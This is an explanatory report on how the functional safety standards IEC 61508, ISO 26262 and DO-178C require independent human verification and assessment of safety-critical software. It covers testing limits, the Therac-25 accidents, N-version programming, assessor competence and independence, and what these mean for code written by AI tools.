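# Human verification under ISO 26262, IEC 61508 and DO-178C, and its application to work done by AI tools

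## The three standards and what they ask to be checked

IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and DO-178C govern most of the safety-related software in industrial plant, road vehicles and civil aircraft respectively. Each sets rules for how engineers specify, design, write and test software, and each requires competent people, often independent of the author, to check the results. All three predate AI tools that can draft a requirement, write the code for it and review the outcome, so companies that use these tools have to work out how the rules on checking apply.

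The three standards all concern functional safety, which is roughly the safety that depends on electrical, electronic and programmable equipment acting correctly when needed. A sensor, a controller and a valve that together cut off the flow before a tank bursts provide functional safety, whereas a thick tank wall protects the same people without being functional safety. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter for engineering students in Norway, restricts the term to active systems that respond to hazardous situations, and places firewalls, dikes and design margins in the wider field of technical safety. The boundary is less clear where safety depends on a control function that runs all the time, as in railway signalling or a car's steering, but the standards cover those functions too.

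### Why the standards regulate how software is made

Equipment can fail because of random hardware faults, which come from wear, physical degradation and environmental stress, or systematic faults, which come from mistakes in specification, design or coding. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2012), a guideline to the first edition of ISO 26262, classes all software faults as systematic, together with some hardware faults. Software does not wear out, but if a programmer types the wrong threshold, every copy of the program has it from the day of release. An identical copy running as a backup will therefore produce the same error at the same moment.

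A manufacturer can estimate a relay's failure rate by testing a thousand relays, but nobody can test for the chance that an engineer misunderstood a requirement in the same way. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of Part 1 of the next IEC 61508, states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. It still allows a project to claim that a safety function meets its numerical target if the project has met all the requirements of the standard. This claim rests on convention rather than measurement, and the draft states that the requirements are based on experience and judgement from industrial practice. For software, the strength of the claim therefore depends on the quality of the reviews, analyses and tests behind it.

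Until the 1980s, engineers built the logic of plant safety systems from electromechanical relays. Lundteigen recounts that when programmable controllers arrived, many safety professionals objected that relay logic was easier to understand and verify, that software faults could stay hidden until a rare condition triggered them, and that code was too easy to change. There was also no accepted practice for developing safety-critical software, and industry bodies spent the following years agreeing on one.

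### Origin, scope and legal force

The result was IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. It is a generic standard that product makers can apply directly and industry committees can build their own standards on, as they have for process plants, machinery and railways. The first four of its seven parts cover general requirements, hardware, software and definitions, and are mandatory for anyone claiming compliance. The other three give guidance and examples. The standard follows a system through a "safety lifecycle" of sixteen phases, from first concept to decommissioning.

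ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 for road vehicles. Its first edition, published in November 2011, covered passenger cars up to 3,500 kg (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, 2011). The current edition extends to series-production road vehicles generally, apart from mopeds and certain special vehicles (ISO, 2018). The standard departs from IEC 61508 for practical reasons. IEC 61508 is written for a plant with a control system and often a separate protection system, whereas a car's control systems also keep the occupants safe. Its process has engineers install a system and then validate it on site, which makes no sense for a product made in the hundreds of thousands. Cars also come out of long supply chains, so ISO 26262 adds rules for dividing safety work between a carmaker and its suppliers.

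RTCA, an American aviation standards body, published DO-178C in 2011 with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which calls the identical text ED-12C. *An introduction to DO-178C* (2025), by the avionics software tool vendor Ansys, describes the standard as a set of objectives with associated activities and evidence. A company may choose its own design method, coding rules and tools as long as it can show that it has met the objectives. DO-178C covers only software, and a companion guideline, ARP4754B, covers the aircraft systems in which the software runs.

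None of the three standards is a law, and they differ in force. Aviation authorities require manufacturers to show that they comply with airworthiness regulations, and recognise DO-178C as a means of doing so. A manufacturer can propose another means but must then persuade the authority that it is adequate. IEC 61508 has weaker legal standing. The consultancy Gofore's article *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) notes that the standard is not harmonised under any EU directive. Following it therefore creates no automatic presumption that a product meets EU law. Its practical force comes from customers and from certification companies, such as exida and the German TÜV firms, which issue certificates against it. ISO 26262 is also voluntary. Customers apply it to suppliers through contracts, including the "development interface agreement", in which customer and supplier agree who produces and who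 reviews what.

New editions of two of the standards are close. The second edition of IEC 61508, published in April 2010 (IEC, 2010), is still in force. National committees approved the drafts of all seven parts of the third edition, with a few votes against Parts 1 and 4. Final drafts followed, according to Electrosuisse's *Jahresbericht 2025 TK 065* (2026), a Swiss committee's annual report. Voting on the final draft of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's 2026 record for Part 1, which still lists the edition as in development. The third edition adds more detailed requirements on people's competence and a new annex on how independent those who verify, validate and assess must be.

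The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a page from a British industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. This forecast is weak evidence by itself, because the same page dates an earlier draft a year later than IEC circulated it, but it is reasonably consistent with a vote that closed in November.

The revision of ISO 26262 is less far along. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026) shows that a twelve-week ballot on the draft third edition of that part, which covers supporting processes, opened on 14 October 2026 and runs into January 2027. UL, a testing and certification company, predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new edition would be released some time in 2027. That remains possible, though probably not early in the year. For aircraft software, the Ansys introduction, last modified in September 2026,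 still presents the 2011 text of DO-178C as the key document.

### How strict the checking has to be

All three standards are stricter where the danger is greater, but each has its own grades. IEC 61508 uses the safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. A SIL applies to one safety function, such as closing a particular valve at high pressure, not to a whole system. For each level, the standard sets a range of permitted failure, which is measured one way if the function has to act less than once a year and another way if it has to act more often.

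| SIL | Average probability of failing when needed (less than one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Lundteigen works through a SIL 2 function with a permitted failure probability of 0.005, or at most one failure in 200 demands. If demands occur about once a year, the rate of the hazardous event is the demand rate times the failure probability, or 1 × 0.005 a year. That is one event in 200 years instead of about one a year, so the function cuts the risk by a factor of 200.

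This arithmetic works much better for hardware than for software. The SIL matters for software because it also sets how much care the developers must take. A SIL 3 function has more and stricter requirements on design, procedures and tools than a SIL 1 function.

ISO 26262 replaces the SIL with the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which runs from A to D. Engineers derive it from three judgements about a hazardous event: how severe the harm would be, how often people are in a situation where it could happen, and whether the driver or others could still control the outcome. For example, an airbag that goes off without a crash can injure the driver and cause a collision. This could happen on any journey, and the driver can do little about it, so engineers commonly assign the hazard ASIL D. Unlike a SIL, an ASIL does not start from a target probability, although the standard sets probabilistic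 hardware targets for the higher levels.

In aviation, the software level depends on the worst effect that anomalous software behaviour could have on the aircraft. Level A covers catastrophic failures such as a crash, and Level E covers software with no effect on safety, such as seat-back entertainment. Ansys gives the flight management system as an example of Level C, because the pilot has to do its work by hand if it fails. A is the strictest level for aircraft software but the most lenient ASIL for cars. There is no official conversion between the three standards' scales.

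### One requirement, from hazard to release

A work product is what a project produces by meeting a requirement of the standard. It can be a text file, a requirements database, an executable model, a piece of code or a test report. The table below uses the airbag example to show how one work product leads to the next. ISO's guideline covers the example up to the technical safety concept, and the later rows continue it for illustration.

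| Work product | Content for the airbag | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and risk assessment | The airbag may deploy without a crash | Verification; confirmation review |
| Safety goal, with its ASIL | The airbag does not deploy unless a crash requires it | Verification against the hazard analysis |
| Functional safety concept | A redundant function detects whether the car is in a collision | Verification against the safety goal |
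| Technical safety concept | Two independent accelerometers, mounted on different axes, and two independent firing circuits; the airbag fires only if both circuits close | Verification against the functional concept |
| Software safety requirement | Software closes a circuit only if deceleration stays above a set threshold for a set time | Verification against the technical concept |
| Software design and code | A routine that filters, compares and times the sensor signal | Verification by review and analysis |
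| Test specification and report | Cases below, at and above the threshold, with results | Verification by test |
| Validation report | Behaviour of the complete car on rough roads, over kerbs and in crashes | Validation |
| Safety case | The argument, with all the evidence above, that the airbag system is acceptably safe | Confirmation review; functional safety assessment |
| Release documentation | The decision to start series production | Approval |

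Verification compares a work product with the one it came from, so it can miss an error that both share. If the software requirement contains the wrong threshold, a programmer can implement it faithfully, a tester can derive correct test cases from it, and every test will pass. Someone has to find the error when reviewing the requirement itself or during validation, when engineers check that the finished system is safe in its intended use. ISO 26262 places validation before release for series production, while IEC 61508 places it after installation at the plant.

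In a functional safety assessment, an assessor judges the system as a whole. In the airbag example, a verifier checks that the design has the two accelerometers and two firing circuits that the technical concept requires. An assessor also checks whether anyone has analysed what the two channels share, such as a power supply, because one fault there could defeat both. In ISO 26262, the term "confirmation measures" covers these assessments, audits of the process and confirmation reviews of selected work products. At the end of the assessment, the assessor recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection of the system's functional safety. Approval is a separate step, which at a carmaker is the decision to release for production.

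The assessor relies heavily on the safety case. ISO's guideline divides it into requirements, argument and evidence, and warns that projects often neglect the argument. For example, a company can submit many pages of test results without explaining why they show that the airbag won't deploy on a bumpy road.

Aircraft software follows much the same process, with different terms. Developers turn system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements and an architecture, then into source code and finally into the executable program. They must trace each step to the next, and requirements to tests. Verification under DO-178C combines reviews, analyses and tests. It also applies to the verification work itself, so someone has to review the test cases and establish that they cover the requirements. The system requirements are validated in the system-level process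 under ARP4754B, and approval comes from the aviation authority.

### AI in the product and AI as a development tool

AI can enter this chain of work in two places, and the standards treat them very differently. The first is the product itself. For example, a neural network that recognises pedestrians and triggers a car's brakes is part of the delivered system, so its errors can directly affect how the car behaves. For AI used in the product, the IEC draft of Part 1 sorts the software into three technology classes. The draft applies in full to Class I, and to Class II together with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, it contains only a note that the SIL concept can still apply to the hardware that runs the algorithm.

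AI can also be used during development. An engineer may ask a language model to draft the airbag's software requirement, write the routine that implements it, propose test cases or review a colleague's design. Only ordinary code goes into the car, not the model, and people can read, analyse and test that code like any other. The definition of a work product does not depend on who or what wrote it. From here on, this report covers AI used as a development tool in this sense.

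The technology classes describe software in the product, so they do not settle how to treat such a tool. That depends on the rules on human checking and software tools, which determine when a tool's output needs checking and when the tool itself needs qualification. The third edition of IEC 61508 brings changes here too. IEC's 2026 record for Part 3, the software part, lists new requirements for "off-line support tools", meaning tools that help to develop software but do not run in the finished system. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 4 distinguishes direct verification of a tool's output, which depends on no other software tool, from indirect verification, which depends on one or more other tools or takes place after engineers have integrated the output with other elements of the system. Under those definitions, an engineer who reads AI-written code against its requirement verifies it directly,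 while one who relies on a second AI model to review the code verifies it indirectly.

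## Why the author's own check is not enough

Programmers catch many of their own mistakes by testing and rereading their work. The three standards require more because tests alone cannot show the very low failure rates that critical systems need, because authors tend to repeat their misunderstandings when they check their own work, and because someone must be accountable for deciding that a system is safe. These are good reasons to check critical software further, but they are much weaker evidence that the required checks work, and critics of the standards have focused on this lack of evidence.

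### How long a failure-free test would have to run

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, treat a control program as a routine that runs repeatedly on changing inputs. If each run has the same small chance p of failing, and the program runs K times an hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is (1 − p)^(KT). For small p, this is very close to e^(−rT), where r = Kp is the failure rate per hour.

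A tester who wants confidence C that the true rate is below r can turn this around. A program with a rate of r or worse would survive T hours with a probability of at most e^(−rT). The test has to be long enough that such a program would pass no more often than 1 − C. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives:

T = −ln(1 − C) / r

For 99% confidence, −ln(0.01) is about 4.6, so if r is one in a billion per hour, T is about 4.6 billion hours. The table gives T for the upper limits of the SIL bands for continuous operation and for this stricter rate.

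| Failure rate to rule out (per hour) | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence | Years with one copy | Years with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (SIL 1 limit) | 460,000 | 53 | 0.05 |
| 10⁻⁶ (SIL 2 limit) | 4.6 million | 525 | 0.5 |
| 10⁻⁷ (SIL 3 limit) | 46 million | 5,250 | 5 |
| 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4 limit) | 460 million | 52,500 | 53 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 525,000 | 525 |

One failure spoils the result, and the repaired program is a new program that has to start again.

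The one-in-a-billion figure comes from civil aviation, where it limits catastrophic failures. It is less extreme than it looks, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). The figure officially excludes software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini object that if it comes from an analysis of the risk to the aircraft, it has to cover every cause of failure, including design mistakes.

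One way engineers have tried to get around the arithmetic is to record how quickly failures become rarer as programmers repair faults, and to extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Programmers first find the faults that cause frequent errors, and the remaining faults can cause errors extremely rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

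Running the tests faster than real time helps more, at least for slow systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight control system takes ten or more inputs a second, so it gains nothing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence then depends on whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers right or wrong are correct.

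Testing is also more useful for protection systems that act only on demand. The same formula then counts demands instead of hours, and 46,000 realistic demands without a failure would support a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand. Simulating that many emergencies is a lot of work, but feasible. Under British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s, no one could assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

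The argument that testing falls short is decisive for the strictest levels and much weaker for the lowest. It does not establish that human review makes up the difference, and nobody has shown that a design review takes a program from one failure in a million hours to one in a billion. Mathematical proof can cover cases that tests never will, but it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and somebody still has to judge whether that description fits the real machine.

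### The Therac-25 and its maker's checks

An author who has misread a requirement will probably misread it again when checking the code and write tests that expect the wrong answer. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), is the usual example of the danger of relying on a developer's own assurances. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, causing deaths and serious injuries.

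*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs how AECL developed the machine, largely from letters, lawsuits and regulators' files. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from routines for an older machine. There was very little documentation, and AECL seems to have done little testing of the software separately from the complete machine. Its quality assurance manager told users that the software had 2,700 hours of testing, then explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. By the formula above, even 2,700 hours without a failure would show, at 99% confidence, only that the software fails less often than about once every 590 hours.

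The Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to stop an unsafe beam. In the later Therac-25, AECL left much of this protection to software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming errors on the ground that extensive testing had reduced them, yet it assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the event "Computer selects wrong energy" without justification. The Therac-20 turned out to contain the same software error that Leveson and Turner link to the deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks had kept the error from hurting anyone.

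AECL's checks were no better after the accidents began. It told two hospitals that an overdose was impossible. After an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, it blamed a switch failure that its engineers could not reproduce, and claimed that the repair had made the machine safer by five orders of magnitude. In March 1987, users complained that nobody independent had evaluated the software. AECL's quality assurance manager replied that two outside experts had reviewed it, but Leveson and Turner report that he could not name them.

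Reviewers from outside AECL did better once they had access. A reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noticed that test results AECL had submitted as proof that a correction worked showed the opposite. A technician had filled in the form wrongly, and no one at AECL had caught it. The FDA also required an independent safety analysis. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's paper, an outside consultant inspected the code for the most dangerous functions. The inspection found no faulty path in the code for beam scanning and energy selection, but the code was too complex, and the time too short, to give high confidence in it. AECL therefore added hardware interlocks for both functions. The useful result of the review was this doubt, which the code's programmer would have had less reason to admit.

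The Therac-25 case is weaker evidence for independent checking than its fame suggests. AECL also lacked proper documentation, hardware backups and a system for following up incidents, and Leveson and Turner warn against picking out a single cause. They do not report that the programmer misread a requirement. Some of the faults were race conditions, in which the outcome depends on the timing of tasks that share data, and a second reader could easily have missed them.

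Leveson and Turner add that the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors, since most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), written by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, also finds that requirements are by far the largest source of failures. These findings strengthen the argument about misreading, but they also show the limits of what an independent code reviewer can do, as with the wrong threshold in the airbag example.

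### Separate teams make the same mistakes

One remedy for a single author's mistakes is to have several people do the job separately. In N-version programming, different teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. The calculated benefit is very large if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that two or more versions fail together in a given hour is about one in 100 million, but if they aren't, it could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

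*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

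Six of the versions never failed, and the worst got more than 99% of the cases right. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight versions failed. If the versions had failed independently, we would expect about 126 such cases from their individual failure rates. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

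The common faults appeared in versions from both universities, so shared background does not seem to explain them. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification explained them either. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes.

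Some problems are harder than others, and this alone makes failures coincide, even between teams that have never met. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two versions fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together on one input in a million, but the real figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

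Knight and Leveson state most of the experiment's limits. It used students and a single problem, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. According to Butler and Finelli, later experiments by others confirmed the main result. Littlewood and Strigini read the experiments as showing that using several versions improves reliability over a single version, though by far less than it would if the versions failed independently. The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce, as *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes, but those versions may share errors too.

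Knight and Leveson studied programs, not reviews, but extending their result to human checking is a reasonable analogy, because a passage that misled the author may well mislead the reviewer. If the author and a colleague each miss one fault in ten, one cannot simply assume in a safety case that only one in 100 gets past both. Independence in the standards means separation between people, such as a different person, department or company. That can remove some causes of shared error, such as attachment to one's own work or pressure from the same manager, but the author and reviewer still have the specification, the training and the difficulty of the problem in common.

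### Someone who can refuse to sign

Approval by a person also establishes who is accountable, which has little to do with finding faults. In one of the Therac-25 lawsuits, none of the AECL employees whom lawyers questioned could say what education or experience the programmer had. He had left the company in 1986. To prevent this kind of gap, the National Research Council committee held that wherever software has to be certifiably dependable, everyone should know who is professionally and legally accountable if it fails. The committee would generally place that accountability on whoever claims the software is dependable, which may be a manufacturer or a certifier, so naming an individual engineer goes further than the committee did.

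Accountability to an assessor matters most when the assessor can refuse certification. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA paper by Graydon and Holloway on whether software safety standards work, describes how this power could improve safety even if the text of a standard is imperfect. Developers work more carefully because they know an assessor may refuse to certify their system, and the assessor can demand a safer design before agreeing to certify it.

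The FDA used its power over AECL in much this way, and got a safer machine without having to find every software fault. In February 1987 it rejected the company's plan of corrections as insufficient and insisted on a hardware interlock for the machine's turntable. It also asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment until the FDA had approved an amended plan and AECL had carried it out. AECL went through five revisions of the plan.

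This works only if the person who signs understands the work, has time to examine it and can refuse without seriously harming their career. Otherwise the signature only identifies someone to blame. Leveson and Turner also warn that strict rules can shift responsibility from the manufacturer to the government, and that a company may feel it has done its duty once it has followed the standard. None of these writers measured whether a named approver reduces the number of faults. Still, of the reasons for human approval, this one depends least on how good the tools are, because an AI tool cannot lose a licence or appear in court. A person would have to answer for its output even if it checked code better than any engineer.

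### The dispute over evidence

Critics accept most of this but ask for proof that the required process delivers the claimed integrity. The National Research Council committee found a "pervasive lack of evidence" about how well development methods and certification schemes work. It called developers' claims of extraordinary dependability "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible" when they were based on having followed a prescribed process. Graydon and Holloway reach a similar conclusion about DO-178C, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what following the practices for a given SIL allows a project to claim about a system's dependability.

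Even a perfect record on past projects is weak evidence that the next one will succeed. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has produced a sufficiently reliable system in each of n past projects. For someone with no earlier opinion of the method, the probability that the next project also succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next system misses its reliability target. Even this figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the projects are alike and that we know the earlier ones really succeeded.

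Defenders of the standards have a serious argument in the service record, especially in aviation. In 2007 the National Research Council committee wrote that software had not generally been directly blamed for an aviation disaster, although it had contributed to some accidents and near misses. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, have since damaged that record. In both, flight control software acted as designed on readings from one faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. But airliners have flown an immense number of hours on software developed under DO-178C and its predecessors, and very few have crashed because of that software.

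It is hard to know what to credit for a good safety record. Graydon and Holloway point out that careful developers might produce safe software and also comply with the standard, without compliance making the software safe. Nobody has properly measured the correlation between the two, which would be hard because editions change, assessors differ in strictness and many products are used too little to reveal very rare failures. A good record with older systems may also not carry over to more complex ones. The National Research Council committee thought that the record of avionics software probably owed much to the industry's safety culture, with its attention to detail and aversion to risk. It added that much of the benefit of DO-178B, the edition then in force, might come from the culture its rules create. This partly defends the standard, but it credits the habits created by the rules more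 than any particular review or test.

The criticism applies most strongly to the numerical claims. No one has shown that following a list of SIL 4 practices leads to fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that good practice is better evidence that a program may contain no faults than that it fails at a particular rate. It is easier to believe the more modest claims that the standards catch known kinds of mistake, keep incompetent developers out, and give assessors something to enforce. Graydon and Holloway list all of these as possible meanings of a standard that "works", but the evidence for them is also thin.

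They also give a practical reason to find out why the standards work, if they do. Without that knowledge, a seemingly harmless change in practice could remove whatever has been keeping people safe. Having an AI tool write the first draft of the code may be such a change, because the engineer reviewing it can no longer ask a colleague who worked through the problem to explain the choices. The service record that defenders cite comes overwhelmingly from software that people wrote.

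## IEC 61508: competence, verification and independent assessment

Clause 6 of IEC 61508 Part 1 requires an organisation responsible for a safety-related system, or for one phase of its life, to name the people who carry that responsibility, tell them what it covers and make sure they are competent. Verifiers then check the output of each phase, and clause 8 governs the independent assessment.

### Who counts as competent

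Competence means the training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications suited to a person's duties. The requirement covers everyone who works on any phase, including managers. It was only advice in an annex to the first edition, but the 2010 edition moved it into clause 6 and made it mandatory.

That annex, in IEC's 1997 final draft of the first edition, lists nine factors for judging competence. Four cover a person's knowledge of the application (presses or boilers, say), the technology, safety engineering for that technology, and the law. Three others are the consequences of a system failure, the SIL, and the novelty of the design, the application or the design procedures. Competence should be judged more strictly as any of these three increases. The last two are previous experience and qualifications, which count only as far as they are relevant to the duty. The more competence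 a job demands, the more closely a person's past work should match it.

The factor about new design procedures is relevant to AI tools. A team that has always written its own code and now reviews code from a language model is following a new procedure. On a plain reading, the company should therefore require greater competence from its reviewers than before.

The company has to document each person's training, experience and qualifications. But the factors for judging competence include no minimum requirement, such as a number of years of experience or a particular examination, so two careful managers could reach different conclusions about the same engineer.

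Professional bodies have tried to supply the missing detail, mostly for assessors. The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013), from a group linked to four British engineering bodies, divides competence into technical skills, knowledge and behaviour. It refers to an existing three-level scale: people who need supervision, people who can work without it, and experts, who know how systems have failed and can handle novel situations. Evidence of competence can include projects on a CV, courses with an examination, published papers and work on standards committees, but training alone is not enough.

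Under behaviour, the framework includes resisting improper influence and recognising threats to one's independence. According to the framework, customers who hire an assessor do not usually specify behaviour. That seems a mistake, because even a knowledgeable assessor is of little use if they give way to a project manager.

Assessors can also join a public register, as described in the CASS Scheme Association's *The CASS Registered Functional Safety Assessor Scheme Manual* (2025). The association is a non-profit that publishes free checklists for assessing work against IEC 61508. Applicants state which standards, lifecycle phases and technologies they can assess. A proposer from the field reviews their evidence, and a referee vouches for their integrity. A panel of at least two people then decides on the application, and at least one of them must be competent in the area the applicant claims.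 Assessors must renew their registration every three years.

The association acknowledges that its panel reviews documents and may waive the interview, and that registration is not a certificate of competence under ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for certifying people. Whoever appoints an assessor still has to decide whether that person suits the job.

### Verification after each phase

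The 2010 edition requires every lifecycle phase to be verified by analysis, mathematical reasoning or tests, according to the definition reproduced in The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019). Clause 7.18 of Part 1 sets out the detailed rules for the overall lifecycle, clause 7.9 of Part 2 those for the system, and clause 7.9 of Part 3 those for its software. The example document lists in IEC's 1997 draft include a verification plan and report for all phases, plus a module test report and a code review report for coding.

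Lundteigen gives an example, prepared with Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, of how one requirement gains detail from phase to phase. In the example, the software must shut down a reactor at high pressure. In the architecture, pressure readings pass through a safety input module to a safety controller, which sends commands to the valves through an output module. The detailed design names the pressure transmitter, PT-101, and gives its connection as node 3, rack 1, card 2, channel 5. A verifier of the architecture would check that it provides everything the requirement needs. A verifier of the detailed design would also compare that address with the wiring drawings, because code that reads channel 6 could run without errors but fail to protect the reactor.

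Parts 2 and 3 contain long tables of techniques, with a recommendation for each SIL. A project must use a "mandatory" technique and must explain why if it omits a "highly recommended" one. It can replace a "recommended" technique with something of similar capability without giving reasons. Some entries also state how effective the technique has to be. This description draws on Lundteigen's versions of Table B.2 in Part 2, on system design, and Table A.3 in Part 3, on programming languages and tools.

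| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documenting each development step (Part 2) | Mandatory, low | Mandatory, low | Mandatory, medium | Mandatory, high |
| Inspections and walk-throughs (Part 2) | No recommendation | Recommended, low | Recommended, medium | Recommended, high |
| Formal, mathematical methods (Part 2) | No recommendation | Recommended, low | Recommended, medium | Recommended, high |
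| Strongly typed programming language (Part 3) | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Static analysis of error-prone language features (Part 3) | No recommendation | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

In a walk-through, the author usually leads colleagues through the work. An inspection is more formal, with assigned roles and a record of every defect. Static analysis means examining code without running it, usually with a tool. The standard puts such tools in one of three classes, T1 to T3.

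Table B.2 alone does not require anyone to read a design line by line, even at SIL 4. A project has to select at least one measure from a group of six that includes inspections and walk-throughs, as well as simulation.

Adaptations of the standard can require verification measures at different safety integrity levels (SILs). *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) draws on IEC 61508 in its recommendations for American mining equipment, which use three SILs instead of four. The recommendations call for static analysis at every level, but for design reviews, unit tests and an independent validator only at SIL 3.

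The technique tables do not specify who should do the checking. IEC 61508's independence tables apply to assessors, so they do not prevent a colleague on the same team from verifying a programmer's code. The new annex in the third edition will also cover verifiers and validators.

### What the assessor does

Clause 8 requires a functional safety assessment but does not require a regulator to choose the assessors. The company responsible for the work usually chooses them, so assessors often judge their own employer or client. Before the assessment starts, the assessors and the managers responsible for functional safety must both approve a plan for it. The plan covers, among other things, the assessment's resources and the assessors' competence and independence.

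Validation under IEC 61508 takes the safety requirements as given, but the assessor must also judge whether they are complete and sufficient. The 61508 Association cites research by Britain's Health and Safety Executive to argue that specification errors caused almost half of past serious incidents. It adds that assessors often find that the safety requirements leave out details such as how often a function will have to act, how fast it must respond, or what should happen when it detects a failure in itself.

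Assessors must also look at the results of functional safety audits, which check whether people follow the planned procedures. Auditors do not judge whether the system is safe, and a project needs both an audit and an assessment.

Lundteigen describes an assessment as spot checks of the main documents combined with interviews or a workshop. One or two people typically need a few days to prepare, then one or two days for the visit. In that time they can notice that a project has skipped an analysis, but they would probably miss a subtle coding fault, so the assessment depends heavily on earlier verification.

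The assessor finally recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection, the same three options as in ISO 26262, which calls the second "conditional acceptance". Nunns, writing for the engineering company ABB in *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain*, explains that the current edition of IEC 61508 also sets minimum contents for the assessor's report. The report must identify exactly what the assessor examined, the conditions assumed, the evidence and methods used, and any deviations from the standard. Nunns treats qualified acceptance as a finding of insufficient evidence, which the project has to remedy, within an agreed period if the assessment is at an earlier stage. Many qualified acceptances occur because the client never formally reviewed and approved key documents. Rejection means that the assessor has serious concerns, and it leads to a reassessment.

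### How independent the assessor has to be

The standard recognises three degrees of independence. An independent person has no part in, or direct responsibility for, the activities under assessment. An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for those activities. An independent organisation has separate management and other resources, but it can belong to the same company. A small firm may have to hire an outsider even for the role of independent person.

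Two tables set the minimum level of independence for assessors. One is based on the consequences of a failure and applies to most of the lifecycle, including hazard analysis, installation and operation. The other is based on SIL and applies while engineers design and build the system and its software. Both follow the same pattern, so one table can show them together, although a given consequence does not always lead to the SIL on the same row.

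| Consequence of failure | SIL | Minimum under X1 | Minimum under X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: minor injury | 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| B: serious permanent injury, or one death | 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| C: several deaths | 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| D: very many deaths | 4 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

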